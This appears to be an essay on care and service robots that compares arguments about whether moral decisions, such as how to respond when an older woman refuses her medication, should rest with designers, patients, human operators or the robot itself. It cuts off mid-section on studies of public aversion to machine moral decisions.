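# Keeping moral decisions with humans in the design of care and service robots

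## Care robots, their operators and moral decisions

A care robot is a service robot that helps look after people. Service robots are the broad class of robots that do useful tasks for people outside industrial production. Some care robots help the carer, for instance by lifting a patient or fetching supplies. Others deal directly with the person in care, for instance by reminding them to take a tablet or handing them a drink. Because care robots work close to people who are ill, frail or alone, a wrong move can injure or humiliate someone, or leave them without help, so somebody has to judge what the robot should do.

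Some designers and ethicists want a person, such as a nurse in the room or a remote operator, to make a care robot's moral decisions. They expect people to accept and trust the robot more readily that way, and they want someone to be accountable for what it does. Other researchers are trying to build robots that make moral decisions themselves. The two groups sometimes misunderstand each other because they do not always mean the same thing by "moral decision".

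### The robots and where they work

The robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, takes its definition of a service robot from the same standard. The term covers machines in personal or professional use that do useful tasks "for humans or equipment" (IFR, *Service Robots*). ISO now classifies medical robots separately, but IFR still counts them alongside service robots. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe (2016) uses "care robot" for a robot that assists a nurse in healthcare. The wider sense also includes a robot that attends someone at home with no nurse present.

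Hospitals already use autonomous mobile platforms to move materials, which leaves clinical staff more time for patients, according to IFR's *Editorial WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025). IFR's announcement for 2025, which LiveNews.co.nz carried as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), put worldwide sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. The next largest group, hospitality robots, includes telepresence robots, which let a person see and speak in a room from somewhere else. Suppliers also sold 8,400 surgical robots and about 7,000 full-size humanoids. Most current uses of humanoids, which attract a great deal of attention, are specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely.

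Robots that look after people at home are much rarer. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) recorded only 536 sales of them in 2024, against some 20 million consumer robots, nearly all of which did household chores. IFR attributes this to homes being less orderly and to tasks centred on people demanding more safety and reliability. The figures come from a sample of suppliers and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry, so the true number is probably higher, though it would have to be far higher for care robots to be common in homes.

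### From remote control to autonomy

The operator is the person who directs, supervises or is responsible for a robot while it works, whether on site or remotely. Van Wynsberghe measures a robot's autonomy by how much operator input it needs to do its task. Remote-controlled robots are the least autonomous, since the operator steers every movement and the robot only extends the operator's reach.

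Supervised robots fall in the middle. They work on their own for stretches and wait for a person at certain points. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz imagines one in the home of a largely immobile patient. It prepares food, feeds the patient and makes sure the patient takes the required medicine, but it must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication.

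An autonomous robot works without such input. In *Making Moral Machines*, the philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan count a vehicle as autonomous if it can drive many routes and respond to what it meets on the way, but not a robot that can only follow a single pre-programmed route, even though nobody is steering it.

This scale measures how much help a robot needs with its task, not who makes the moral judgements. A hospital transport robot may cross a whole building unaided without having to make any moral judgement, while a robot that needs constant help with its grip might still have a program for ranking patients by need. Van Wynsberghe gives the example of a robot that travels through a building by itself but needs human input to complete its task. A designer can set a robot's independence separately for each function in this way and keep a person involved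 where it matters.

### The refused tablet

Suppose a care robot brings an older woman who lives at home her evening tablet and a glass of water, and she refuses the tablet. She is an adult and, as far as anyone knows, competent to decide. Her doctor prescribed the tablet for a reason. Missing one dose may do nothing, or it may affect her health by morning. She may be refusing because the tablet makes her dizzy, because she thinks she has already taken it, or because she is tired of being told to take it.

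The robot can remind her again, let the matter drop or tell someone. Any of these can wrong her, because repeated reminders and reports to others put pressure on a choice that is hers to make, and dropping the matter may leave her to come to harm. Four parties could decide what happens next.

The designer can decide months in advance how a care robot should handle a refusal, with a rule such as "remind twice, ten minutes apart, then record the refusal and stop". The robot only follows that rule when the situation arises.

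The woman can make the decision herself. The robot either accepts her refusal because the decision is hers, or follows the limits she chose when she first got it on how often it may remind her and whom it may tell. The philosopher James Moor similarly argues in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that a person would still be justified in preferring to choose her own next meal even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose it for her.

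An operator can make the decision when it arises. The robot passes it to a person, which is called a handover. In this case, a nurse on call talks to the woman and decides whether to press her, wait or send someone to see her.

Or the robot can settle it by weighing the considerations on the spot. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a robot for nearly this case and described it in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. They gave a learning program a set of cases in which people had already judged the right course, and the program extracted the principle that a care robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The Andersons put this principle into Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics.

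Before Nao starts, an overseer, typically a physician, enters when the medicine is due, the greatest harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the greatest good the medicine could do and how soon that good would be lost. From this, the robot calculates how far it is satisfying or violating its duties to secure the medicine's benefit, prevent harm and respect the patient's autonomy. These levels change over time, and Nao gives a reminder when the principle favours one. It e-mails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. Nao would presumably give few reminders and send no e-mail about a refused vitamin pill, but would e-mail the overseer before long about a refused heart drug.

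All four parties play a part in this design. The Andersons and the people who judged the sample cases set the principle, and the physician set the stakes by entering the estimates. The patient's refusal is one of the factors that the program weighs on the day. After the e-mail, the decision returns to the physician. Describing Nao as a robot that makes its own moral decisions therefore covers only part of the process.

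### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

The Andersons' work belongs to machine ethics. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) traces the name to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. The field took shape around a symposium in 2005 and a collection that the Andersons edited in 2011. It studies the ethics of the machine itself, which van Wynsberghe contrasts with her own concern, the ethics of the people who design, use and regulate robots.

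Machine ethicists hope to build artificial moral agents, machines that reason about what is right and act on the result without a person's input at the time. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that this reasoning must concern more than safety and security. A lifting robot that stops when its load shifts is therefore not an artificial moral agent, even if stopping prevents harm. Formosa and Ryan also require the machine to cope with complex and novel situations. Machine ethicists want such agents for several reasons, including preventing harm and winning public trust. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be a moral agent in any full sense.

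The field usually uses Moor's classification, which starts far below that level. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. His robot example is the mechanical camel jockey used in Qatar, which had no ethics built into it but reduced the exploitation of children by replacing them as riders.

An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are cockpit warning devices and cash machines that must pay out the right amount. Delivery robots in large warehouses also fit the description, since they stop when a person comes close. Scheutz points out that even this precaution can cause a collision, because a worker about to dash past may run into a robot that has suddenly stopped.

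An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information about a situation, work out what should be done, and reach a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor says such agents act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Nao, with its three duties, is a modest example because it can choose among only a few options.

A *full ethical agent* has all this and also consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's example is a normal adult human. No robot qualifies, so any robot example has to come from fiction, perhaps Andrew in Isaac Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man*, who wants the law to recognise him as human. Moor thinks machine ethics should set full agents aside for now and aim at explicit agents.

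Later arguments rely mainly on the distinction between implicit and explicit agents, which is not sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and Formosa and Ryan also accept that there will be marginal cases. They class a kettle with a circuit-breaker as an implicit agent. Their example of an explicit agent is a self-driving car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewest because that will maximise total happiness.

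But an engineer could write the car's rule as a count of people, with no mention of happiness, and the car would swerve in the same way. The same doubt applies to the robot in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, which uses an internal simulation to estimate the consequences of its actions. Predicting a collision and predicting a harm may be the same computation. If so, a person watching the robot cannot always tell which kind of agent it is, and has to ask how the designers decided what it should do.

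### Being in a moral situation and having a moral role

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation, where an action can wrong, harm or fail someone, from having a moral role, which means judging what ought to be done there. Machine ethicists often argue that robots will need moral reasoning because they will inevitably enter hospitals, homes and battlefields. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will inevitably enter at least healthcare and the military, but deny that they will therefore need moral reasoning.

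Their simplest example is a therapy dog in a home for elderly people. The dog is in a morally charged situation all day, because it could knock a resident over or do her a great deal of good. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, and nobody demands that it reason about ethics.

Their other example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls. It correlates the caller's breathing and speech patterns with the risk of a heart attack and presents the result to the call-handler. The call-handler makes the decision, on which lives depend, and holds all the responsibility for it. Corti is a support system, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins liken to an electrocardiogram in an operating theatre.

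They turn this into a dilemma for machine ethics. In a morally charged situation, people either give the machine a moral role or they do not. Corti is evidence that giving it one is a choice. If people do not give it one, there is little new to discuss, since hospitals have long had microwaves and coffee machines that work without moral reasoning.

Corti supports the distinction better than the dog does. When a resident refuses her medicine, the robot, unlike a dog, must select its next step, and doing nothing is one of its options. Scheutz starts from this feature of robots. He holds that "any ordinary decision-making situation from daily life" can become morally charged, so that whatever the robot does or fails to do may harm someone.

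Scheutz deliberately chooses ordinary cases. In one, a cat jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, the cleaner starts up, and the frightened cat sprains an ankle jumping off. In another, a crying robot doll makes a toddler cry too. Designers build in precautions, but they cannot imagine every way people will use a robot in every setting. Scheutz considers a ban on autonomous robots unrealistic, and the only other way he sees to minimise the harm is to build robots that can detect and resolve morally charged situations much as people do.

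Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this argument would apply to too many machines. Industrial robots have injured and killed workers, so they would need moral reasoning as well. Scheutz also leaves "harm" undefined. If harm includes the misuse of personal data, every connected device in the house can do harm. The television, fridge, alarm clock and kettle would then all have to become artificial moral agents, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins call untenable.

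The reply is effective against the step from "this machine could harm someone" to "this machine needs ethics", but it is less fair to Scheutz's own position. He himself mentions that a coffeemaker can scald its owner, and he treats this as a problem for ordinary engineering. His argument is about machines that choose among several actions in places their designers could not foresee, which a kettle does not do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins notice that he is assuming an autonomous robot, but they take little account of this in their list of appliances.

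The two views are also more compatible than the exchange suggests. Scheutz and his critics can both be right, because even if almost any moment in a home may become morally charged, this does not settle who should do the judging, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue. The woman's refusal is morally charged on either account, but whether the robot has a moral role in it depends on how people have arranged things.

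### When the designer's choice is already in the rule

Many robots fit neither description exactly, because they apply a moral judgement that someone else made earlier. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) gives a clear example, the design for a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. An ordinary robot vacuum sucks up beetles along with the crumbs. Bendel's follows a fixed decision tree, which checks whether something is in the way, whether it is an animal and, if so, how big it is. The machine stops for a ladybird because the suction would endanger it, but a cat is in no danger. The robot combines colour sensors, pattern recognition and image recognition to identify the insect, because other things, such as a piece of pizza, can also be red with spots.

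Bendel annotates the branches of the tree with reasons, some moral and some about cost or safe operation. He does not expect everyone to share the moral ones. Customers who want spiders removed can buy a different device or have this one modified. He describes the cleaner as doing what its owner would do.

On Scheutz's wide definition, the cleaner enters a morally charged situation whenever a beetle crosses the carpet, at least for anyone who cares about beetles. That seems right, but his remedy looks excessive here, because a few yes-or-no questions are enough to deal with the beetle and the machine does not need to reason. By van Wynsberghe and Robbins's standard, the cleaner has no moral role, because Bendel did the moral reasoning when he designed it and the buyer endorsed that reasoning by buying it. That also seems right, but their comparison with microwaves fails. The guard on a microwave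 protects the user from an accident, whereas LADYBIRD's rule depends on a judgement about whether an insect's life is worth an interruption to the cleaning, and people disagree about that. Bendel calls the result a simple moral machine because the considerations are explicit, but they are explicit in notes for developers and buyers, which the cleaner does not use. In Moor's terms, it is closer to an implicit agent whose designer has been unusually open about his moral reasoning.

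A moral decision is a judgement about what ought to be done in a morally charged situation, and a person may make it long before the situation arises. A fixed rule leaves the moral role with a human being, but one who never sees the case to which the rule is applied. Bendel concedes that ladybirds can occasionally become a plague that people have to act against, but his decision tree has no branch for that.

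The stakes are higher when a robot reminds a woman to take a tablet. The rule "Remind twice, ten minutes apart, then record the refusal and stop" contains two moral judgments, though it reads like a technical setting. The number of reminders reflects a view about how much pestering an adult should have to put up with, and the instruction to stop reflects a view about when her safety outweighs her wishes. The designer made both judgments without knowing the woman, the drug or the kind of evening she has had.

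Scheutz shows how attempts to patch such rules create new problems. A designer might begin with "if she refuses, remind her" and then forbid further reminders to prevent nagging. The robot then does nothing, which is wrong if the tablet is vital, so the designer forbids inaction too. Eventually, the robot faces a situation in which every available act is forbidden. It could choose the act it scores as most useful, but nothing guarantees that this score reflects how serious the different wrongs are.

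Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict the setting in which a machine acts. They observe that nobody worries about the unpredictable moves of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, because it can only make moves in a game. A care robot might be restricted in a comparable way by letting it carry only medicines that a person can safely miss, or by having it call an operator whenever someone refuses.

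Even when a robot must consult its operator, the outcome still depends on the designer's judgement. In Scheutz's example, a patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks for medication that would do no harm, but the wireless connection is down and the robot cannot reach the supervisor it must consult. If the robot obeys the rule, the patient suffers because a designer decided that it should never give medication without human approval. The robot must also recognise when a decision needs to be handed to a human. "Not tonight" may be a refusal, a request to come back in an hour or a sign of confusion, and if the robot records it as "later", no nurse will hear of it.

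## Dividing a care task between nurse and robot

Whether a nurse hears about that "not tonight" depends on how designers divide the evening visit between her and the robot. They could give the robot the whole job, from fetching the tablet to responding to the answer, or only the fetching. Van Wynsberghe's method for dividing such tasks, care-centred value-sensitive design, starts with what carers do before a robot is introduced.

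### Values as design requirements

Value-sensitive design is an older method that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed for computer systems. Designers who use it treat moral and social values as requirements from the start, because they think a system's design makes some values easier to realise and others harder. Critics objected that the method gives no reason for choosing one set of values over another. Van Wynsberghe answers them by taking her values from care ethics, though she accepts that a designer could use a theory of duties or of consequences instead.

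Care ethics is a tradition in moral philosophy that starts from relationships and the roles and responsibilities within them. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases and attaches a moral element to each. *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) defines these elements as follows. *Attentiveness* means noticing someone's need and identifying it correctly. *Responsibility* means taking it on oneself to see that the need is met. *Competence* means doing the work well enough to help, since good intentions are not enough. *Responsiveness* means finding out how the person has received the care and whether they now need something else.

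On Tronto's account, a carer who brings an older woman her evening tablet is attentive if she sees that the woman is unsteady on her feet, responsible if she takes it on herself to find out why, and competent if she knows what the drug does. She is responsive if she treats the woman's refusal of the tablet as information about how the care is going. On this account the refusal is part of the care, so a robot that brings the tablet and merely logs the refusal has not completed an act of care.

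Van Wynsberghe calls the fourth element reciprocity and builds it into her definition of a care practice. The activity must answer someone's need, and the giver and the receiver must both take part intentionally. Needs vary between people and change from hour to hour, so a carer has to learn them from the person concerned. The definition excludes mopping a floor, because a floor cannot take part intentionally. It also seems to exclude looking after an infant or a patient in a coma. Van Wynsberghe insists that both deserve care, but her definition fits worst for patients like these, who depend most on someone else's judgement.

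The method has six steps:

1. The researcher visits the ward or home and describes the practice as it happens now, without a robot.
2. She works out how the four values appear in it and who has which role and responsibility.
3. She describes the robot's appearance, its abilities and the human input it needs. If no robot exists yet, the design team imagines one in the light of the first two steps.
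4. She describes the same practice again with the robot in it, from observation if possible.
5. She compares the two descriptions, looking at who does what, how people deal with one another, and which values have gained or lost.
6. She recommends a design, a redesign, a way of introducing the robot or a policy.

In the second step she must describe care as it really is, including its faults. The robot is therefore compared with a real nurse at the end of a long shift, which is fairer than comparing it with an ideal nurse. Early in development the team can still change how much the robot does by itself, but later it can make only small adjustments. Van Wynsberghe expects teams to repeat steps for each new prototype.

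### Goals and practices

After these steps, the designer has a detailed picture of a care task but still has to choose which parts to give to the robot. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) offer a rule for making this choice, adapted from the debate about performance-enhancing technology.

They call an activity *goal-directed* if its main point is a state of affairs outside the activity, as surgery aims at a healthy patient and an ordinary car journey at arriving. An activity is *practice-oriented* if its main point lies largely in doing it. People run round a track to run, not to get somewhere, and friends meet for a drink largely to spend time together. The distinction explains why the same kind of help can improve one activity, as a better scalpel improves surgery, and spoil another, as a lift in a car would spoil a run.

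Most activities have a point of both kinds, and which one stands out depends on how the activity is described. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man moves a handle up and down. An onlooker could truthfully say that he is contracting his muscles, pumping water or doing his job. Nursing tasks can also be described in different ways. A nurse who draws the curtain before a bed bath gives the patient privacy and dignity, but an engineer who describes the task as "wash the patient" will leave out the curtain.

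Their rule permits designers to give a robot at least the goal-directed part of a care activity, as long as the robot does not also take over a role or responsibility that belongs to the practice-oriented part. The rule does not require this division, so a hospital may leave the whole task to nurses. It works best where the two parts can be separated, which is not possible in some care tasks.

### Lifting a patient

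A machine could do the transport part of lifting well, raising a patient from the bed at a suitable angle, speed and force and setting them down safely in a wheelchair. A nurse also makes eye contact, talks, and assesses the patient's neurological and physical condition during the lift. The patient is vulnerable at that moment and learns whether to trust the nurse. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe add that this relationship matters later, when the patient has to be honest about symptoms and take medicines.

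A nurse lifting a patient also talks to them and, through the same movements, feels how they bear weight. A designer therefore cannot give the lifting to a robot without changing the rest of the task. The nurse could stand beside the robot and talk, but she would no longer feel how the patient bears weight.

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think that both descriptions are legitimate and that patients may reasonably differ over which one fits, so they do not conclude that people should do the lifting. One older person may want a machine that gets her out of bed whenever she likes, without anyone's company or compassion. Another may value the contact and refuse a robot even if it is safer. Further study of lifting would not show either person to be mistaken, so Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would rather let older people decide for themselves how others treat them.

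They limit this in two ways. A nursing home has many residents and staff to consider and cannot follow every preference. And a lifting robot, like a human helper, should not drop a competent adult over a high balcony even if she asks it to. They also warn that residents may not have a real choice in practice. Machines may well be cheaper than staff, and an institution that has bought them may use them on everyone, so someone has to make sure that human lifting remains available.

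If patients can decide that being lifted is merely transport, they can make similar decisions about other tasks. The woman at home can decide that her evening tablet is merely a delivery and that she does not want to talk with a nurse when it arrives. Care ethics gives reasons for keeping a nurse in the task, but on this view the patient can reject those reasons.

### The wee-bot

Collecting urine is easier to divide. On a children's cancer ward, nurses collect samples from patients on chemotherapy so that the hospital can test the urine for toxins from the treatment. These toxins can pass through the skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. The collection can also embarrass the patient. A nurse needs to see the child to be attentive, but she can do that without handling the urine.

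In *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots*, van Wynsberghe (2013) proposed a robot for this job, the "wee-bot", to show how her method could lead to technical requirements. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe still called it hypothetical two years later, and their account of how it would work describes the intended steps, not experience on a ward.

The robot first travels to the child's room by itself, since transport alone needs no nurse. It stops at the room and waits for a nurse to indicate that she is there. This stop protects attentiveness, because without it the nurse could leave the whole test to the robot, and the child would lose one of the day's contacts with a person.

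The robot then goes into the bathroom alone and takes the sample from the toilet or waste bin. The design keeps the nurse away for her own safety. The robot never attaches to the child's body, which limits how intrusive it can be. Collecting the sample is the goal-directed part of the task, and competence here means doing it safely and efficiently.

Once the robot has the sample, it goes to the nurse, who is waiting outside the bathroom or the room. It confirms her presence a second time and tells her that it has the sample, which it may already have tested. This step keeps responsibility with the nurse, because she now knows that the sample has been collected and cannot assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

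Finally, the nurse chooses whether to send the robot to the oncology laboratory with the sample or have it complete the analysis and send the results to the oncologist. The robot cannot make this choice for her. Either way, she is responsible for making sure that the oncologist gets the results. This assumes that a person can fairly be held responsible for a process she only partly sees.

The design's strength is that the robot cannot work without the nurse. If only a policy required nurses to accompany the robot, a busy ward would soon drop the policy. However, the stops do not ensure that the nurse pays attention, since she can confirm her presence at the door without looking at the child. Her final choice is mostly logistical, so her moral role lies in what she notices while she is there, which the robot cannot check. The sequence also has no stop for responsiveness, so nothing in it requires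 anyone to ask the child how it went.

A designer could try to copy this arrangement for the evening tablet. The robot would fetch the tablet and water, stop, and open a video link to a nurse before offering them. A nurse would then have to join by video for every dose, though the woman simply swallows most of them. Calling the nurse only after a refusal would take less nursing time, but the robot would then have to recognise the refusal, which is part of the attentiveness that the design was supposed to leave with the nurse. The wee-bot avoids this problem because it stops at doors. A refusal can come at any point, so giving the tablet is more like lifting than like collecting urine.

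### A person in the room

Stokes and Palmer (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Nursing*, divide care tasks differently. They are responding to the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who would divide tasks by comparative advantage. Under that rule, a machine should keep track of which medicines a patient has taken, because it has better memory, and a person should listen to the patient's tone of voice.

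Stokes and Palmer doubt that the human advantage will last. Software can already read fleeting facial expressions better than people can, and they see no reason why it should not become better at reading voices too. If nursing is only a list of tasks, machines will eventually do all of them better. Stokes and Palmer imagine a hospital where robots diagnose, feed and bathe every patient faultlessly, and they expect most people to feel that something is missing there. They argue that the missing element is caring, which is often a way of doing a task and so never appears on the list.

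They therefore sort nursing by two other distinctions. Direct care involves contact with the patient, while indirect care, such as documentation, takes place elsewhere. Fundamental care covers basic physical and psychosocial needs, such as food, comfort, privacy and respect for the patient's choices. A human carer should be in the room by default whenever care is both direct and fundamental. For example, a robot may spoon-feed a patient at dinner, but a person should sit with the patient for conversation or company.

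Stokes and Palmer list giving medicine under both headings, so it falls into this overlap, but they would leave preparing it to a machine. By their default, then, the robot could get the woman's tablet ready, but someone should be with her when she takes it. For a person who lives alone, that requirement would remove much of the reason for having the robot. They allow exceptions for staff shortages, emergencies and patients who prefer a robot by itself. Staff shortages are so common in home care that this exception could easily apply most of the time.

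Their default is stricter than Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe's rule. It is also easier to apply, because an inspector can see whether a carer is in the room. But it has the same weakness as the stops in the wee-bot, because a carer can be in the room without paying attention.

### What carers stand to lose

Most of the reasons given so far for keeping a nurse involved concern the patient, but the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2014) gives one that concerns the carer. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, she argues that people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and good character, and that technology can erode those skills, a process she calls moral deskilling.

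*Rituals and Machines* (2019) applies the argument to care robots. A nurse needs to know what would help a frightened patient and how to do it in a way that comforts him. She learns the second only with patients, by trying repeatedly and seeing how they react. If robots take over the work, new nurses get fewer chances to learn this, even if patients are no worse off. And if the robots do the work as well as people, or patients like them as much, the skill itself may come to seem obsolete.

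Vallor still allows for robots in care, since narrowly designed machines could relieve carers of exhausting work and leave more time for patients. The wee-bot looks like such a machine. But patients may not get that time. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, reports a study by Wright of a Japanese nursing home that was trying out care robots. The robots saved no labour, and staff had to replace social tasks with new ones that involved the machines more than the residents. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential homes for older people and also found that robots could burden carers and limit their capacity to care well. Both findings count against assuming that a robot will give carers more time to practise their skills, though neither shows that carers lost skill.

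Brian Patrick Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. This is a problem for any design that separates routine work from moral decisions too cleanly. Suppose a robot brings people their pills, and the nurse on call deals only with refusals, over a screen, from people she has never met. She still makes the moral decisions, but nurses learn to tell dizziness from weariness during hundreds of uneventful evenings, and the robot now does that evening work. If Vallor is right, a nurse must keep doing some of the routine work to make the moral decisions well.

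*Rituals and Machines* objects to treating deskilling as mainly a design problem, because designers have limited power over how people live and work. It proposes instead to build machines into Confucian rituals, the shared norms for how people in particular roles should treat one another. The objection also applies to van Wynsberghe's method, since a designer who makes the wee-bot wait for a nurse cannot make the hospital employ enough nurses to meet it.

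### Missing principles and missing tools

Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, criticise van Wynsberghe's approach, which she takes from Tronto, as "non-principled". Tronto avoids general principles because she thinks they are too broad to justify what a carer does in a particular case. Pirni and colleagues partly agree. Like Scheutz, they expect added rules to end in conflict, and a robot ordered to protect people might stop them from doing anything at all. But a human carer who does without principles can fall back on empathy and character, which a robot lacks. A few principles would steady its behaviour and limit its freedom of action.

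They propose two principles, autonomy and vulnerability, and call them "orientative", an idea that comes from Kant. An orientative principle guides someone's thinking about what to do without commanding any particular act.

The criticism only partly applies, because Pirni and colleagues are asking what to program into a robot, whereas van Wynsberghe is mainly concerned with the people who design and use it. The wee-bot needs no principles because the nurse brings her own judgement. But the four elements only help a design team identify what to look for in a care task. The team still has to decide what to do when attention to the woman's health conflicts with responsiveness to her wishes. Tronto admits this limit in a passage that Pirni and colleagues quote, where she writes that resolving conflicts in care takes more than an injunction to have the four qualities.

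Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe had already filled part of this gap by including the patient's autonomy, which they say care ethicists tend to play down. Adding vulnerability as a second principle may not help a designer much more. When the woman refuses her tablet, her autonomy is a reason to leave her alone, but her vulnerability is a reason to call someone. Pirni and colleagues see the two principles as complementary, but principles that only give general direction do not settle which should give way. Pirni and colleagues also leave turning the principles into design requirements for later work.

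Engineers have struggled with that step. *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, a study of robot design, describes van Wynsberghe's method as widely acclaimed but reports no known empirical study that had followed it. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because designers find it hard to predict how a robot will affect a care home before it is there, and residents and carers often know too little about robots to help them.

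In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Landuyt (2026) tried to apply the method inside a robotics company. The robot, a Tiago made by PAL Robotics, was meant to carry goods along care corridors without disturbing the people in them. Landuyt concluded that engineers generally want to build ethical robots but lack the tools. In the method's third step, the researcher describes the robot, and in the fourth she assesses the practice with the robot in it. The method has no step for the programming, simulation and prototyping in between, so software defaults determine the robot's priorities. For example, if a navigation program is written to minimise travel time, the robot will favour speed over approachability unless somebody changes the program.

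Landuyt interviewed 19 engineers and carers and found that the two groups meant different things by the same care values. He therefore drew up a hierarchy that links each value to something an engineer can adjust. Responsiveness, for example, became smoothness of movement, measured by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Twenty people, including care receivers, carers and managers, then compared the robot's behaviour in different settings, and they judged the same behaviour differently depending on the setting. The engineers who took part reported that the tools helped them organise what they already knew.

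Van Wynsberghe can answer part of this. She presents the design process as flexible and expects teams to go back through the steps, and the third step already lets them imagine a robot that does not exist. The finding about settings also supports her approach, because she requires researchers to describe the context first. But her steps do not tell an engineer how to turn a value into a number.

Landuyt's numbers do not measure what Tronto calls responsiveness, which means learning from the patient whether the care has met a need. A robot that moves smoothly past a patient is more pleasant to share a corridor with, but it has not learned this. Landuyt accepts Tronto's meaning, and writes that an act of care is complete only once the carer has observed the other person's reaction. His case study involved no physical contact and no refusals. For the evening tablet, an engineer would need some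 measure other than jerk to show whether anyone had understood why the woman refused.

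## Acceptance and trust

Designers who have the robot bring in a nurse when the woman refuses her tablet also expect people to accept and trust the robot more. Psychologists have tested parts of this expectation, mostly by asking people to read short stories about a person or a machine and rate what happens.

### Acceptance, acceptability, trust and reliance

Acceptance is people's willingness to use a robot or have it near them, which a survey can measure. Acceptability is whether there is good reason to use the robot, whatever people feel, and establishing it takes an argument. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of smartphone users, who may accept software that tracks their location, though that does not make the loss of privacy acceptable. Conversely, residents of a care home may refuse a lifting robot that is safe, affordable and considerate, and their refusal does not show that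 anything is wrong with it.

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by whether people feel betrayed or only disappointed when they are let down. A person relies on an alarm clock to wake her, but she trusts a friend who has promised to do so, because she is also counting on the friend's good will. The philosopher Judith Simon, whom van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote, concludes that people can rely on objects but not trust them. People do not usually credit objects with intentions, so they do not feel betrayed by them.

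On this view, the woman can rely on the robot to bring the right tablet at eight o'clock, but she can trust only the people responsible for it. The robot disappoints her if it brings the wrong tablet, but the manufacturer has betrayed her if it knew about the fault and kept quiet. Experimenters seldom make this distinction when they ask how "trustworthy" a robot is, so a participant who gives it a high score may mean only that she expects it to work.

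Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what the public is supposed to trust. If it is the algorithm, someone has to show how it works, what its makers decided and what alternatives they had. If it is the designer, designers need a public code of conduct. If it is the development process, people need standards and certificates like those for fair-trade coffee.

Their list leaves out the operator. If a nurse decides what to do when the woman refuses a tablet, the woman has someone she can trust in Baier's full sense, because a nurse can mean well or badly. This is probably the best trust-based argument for designing the robot to leave the decision to a human. But the woman still has to rely on the robot to notice the refusal and reach the nurse. A failure there may hurt her more than an ordinary breakdown, because it will look to her as if the nurse did not bother to come.

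### Two arguments from trust

The argument that designers should leave moral decisions to people for the sake of acceptance and trust has four premises:

1. People object to robots making moral decisions.
2. They stop objecting if a person makes the decision.
3. People who use such a robot then accept and trust it more.
4. This gain is a good reason to design the robot that way.

Experiments can test every part of this argument except the claim that the gain is a good reason, which is a moral judgement. A weaker form of the argument can still hold if, for example, having a human decide reduces the objection without removing it.

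Machine ethicists respond to the same public unease by proposing the opposite design. Wiegel expects artificial moral agents to increase people's trust and confidence in machines that act for them. The Andersons suggest that machine ethics may be a more realistic answer to public fears about AI than stopping work on the robots people fear. The idea is that an autonomous machine is frightening because it has no internal restraint, so a machine with moral competence should be less frightening. A machine ethicist could add that having a nurse on call reassures people only about the decisions that are referred to her.

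Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this argument treats public acceptance as acceptability and leaves unclear who is to be trusted. They also find it inconsistent to appeal to trust when machine ethicists often argue that robots need moral reasoning because they have become too complex to predict, since an unpredictable machine is hard to trust. Finally, they object to the word "moral" because it invites people to believe that the robot cares about them. This belief may help to sell robots, but it draws users into a one-sided and deceptive relationship.

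The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins concede that people may trust other people who are unpredictable, apparently because the unpredictability has limits. A good nurse may surprise a patient with what she says, but he can be sure that she will not hit him. A machine ethicist can likewise hope for a robot that reliably follows its principles even though nobody can predict its next action. The worry about deception is harder to answer, at least when a manufacturer advertises its robot as moral.

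### How strongly people object

Discussions of the evidence usually start with nine studies that Bigman and Gray published in 2018 in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. They recruited people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid most of them 20 or 30 cents.

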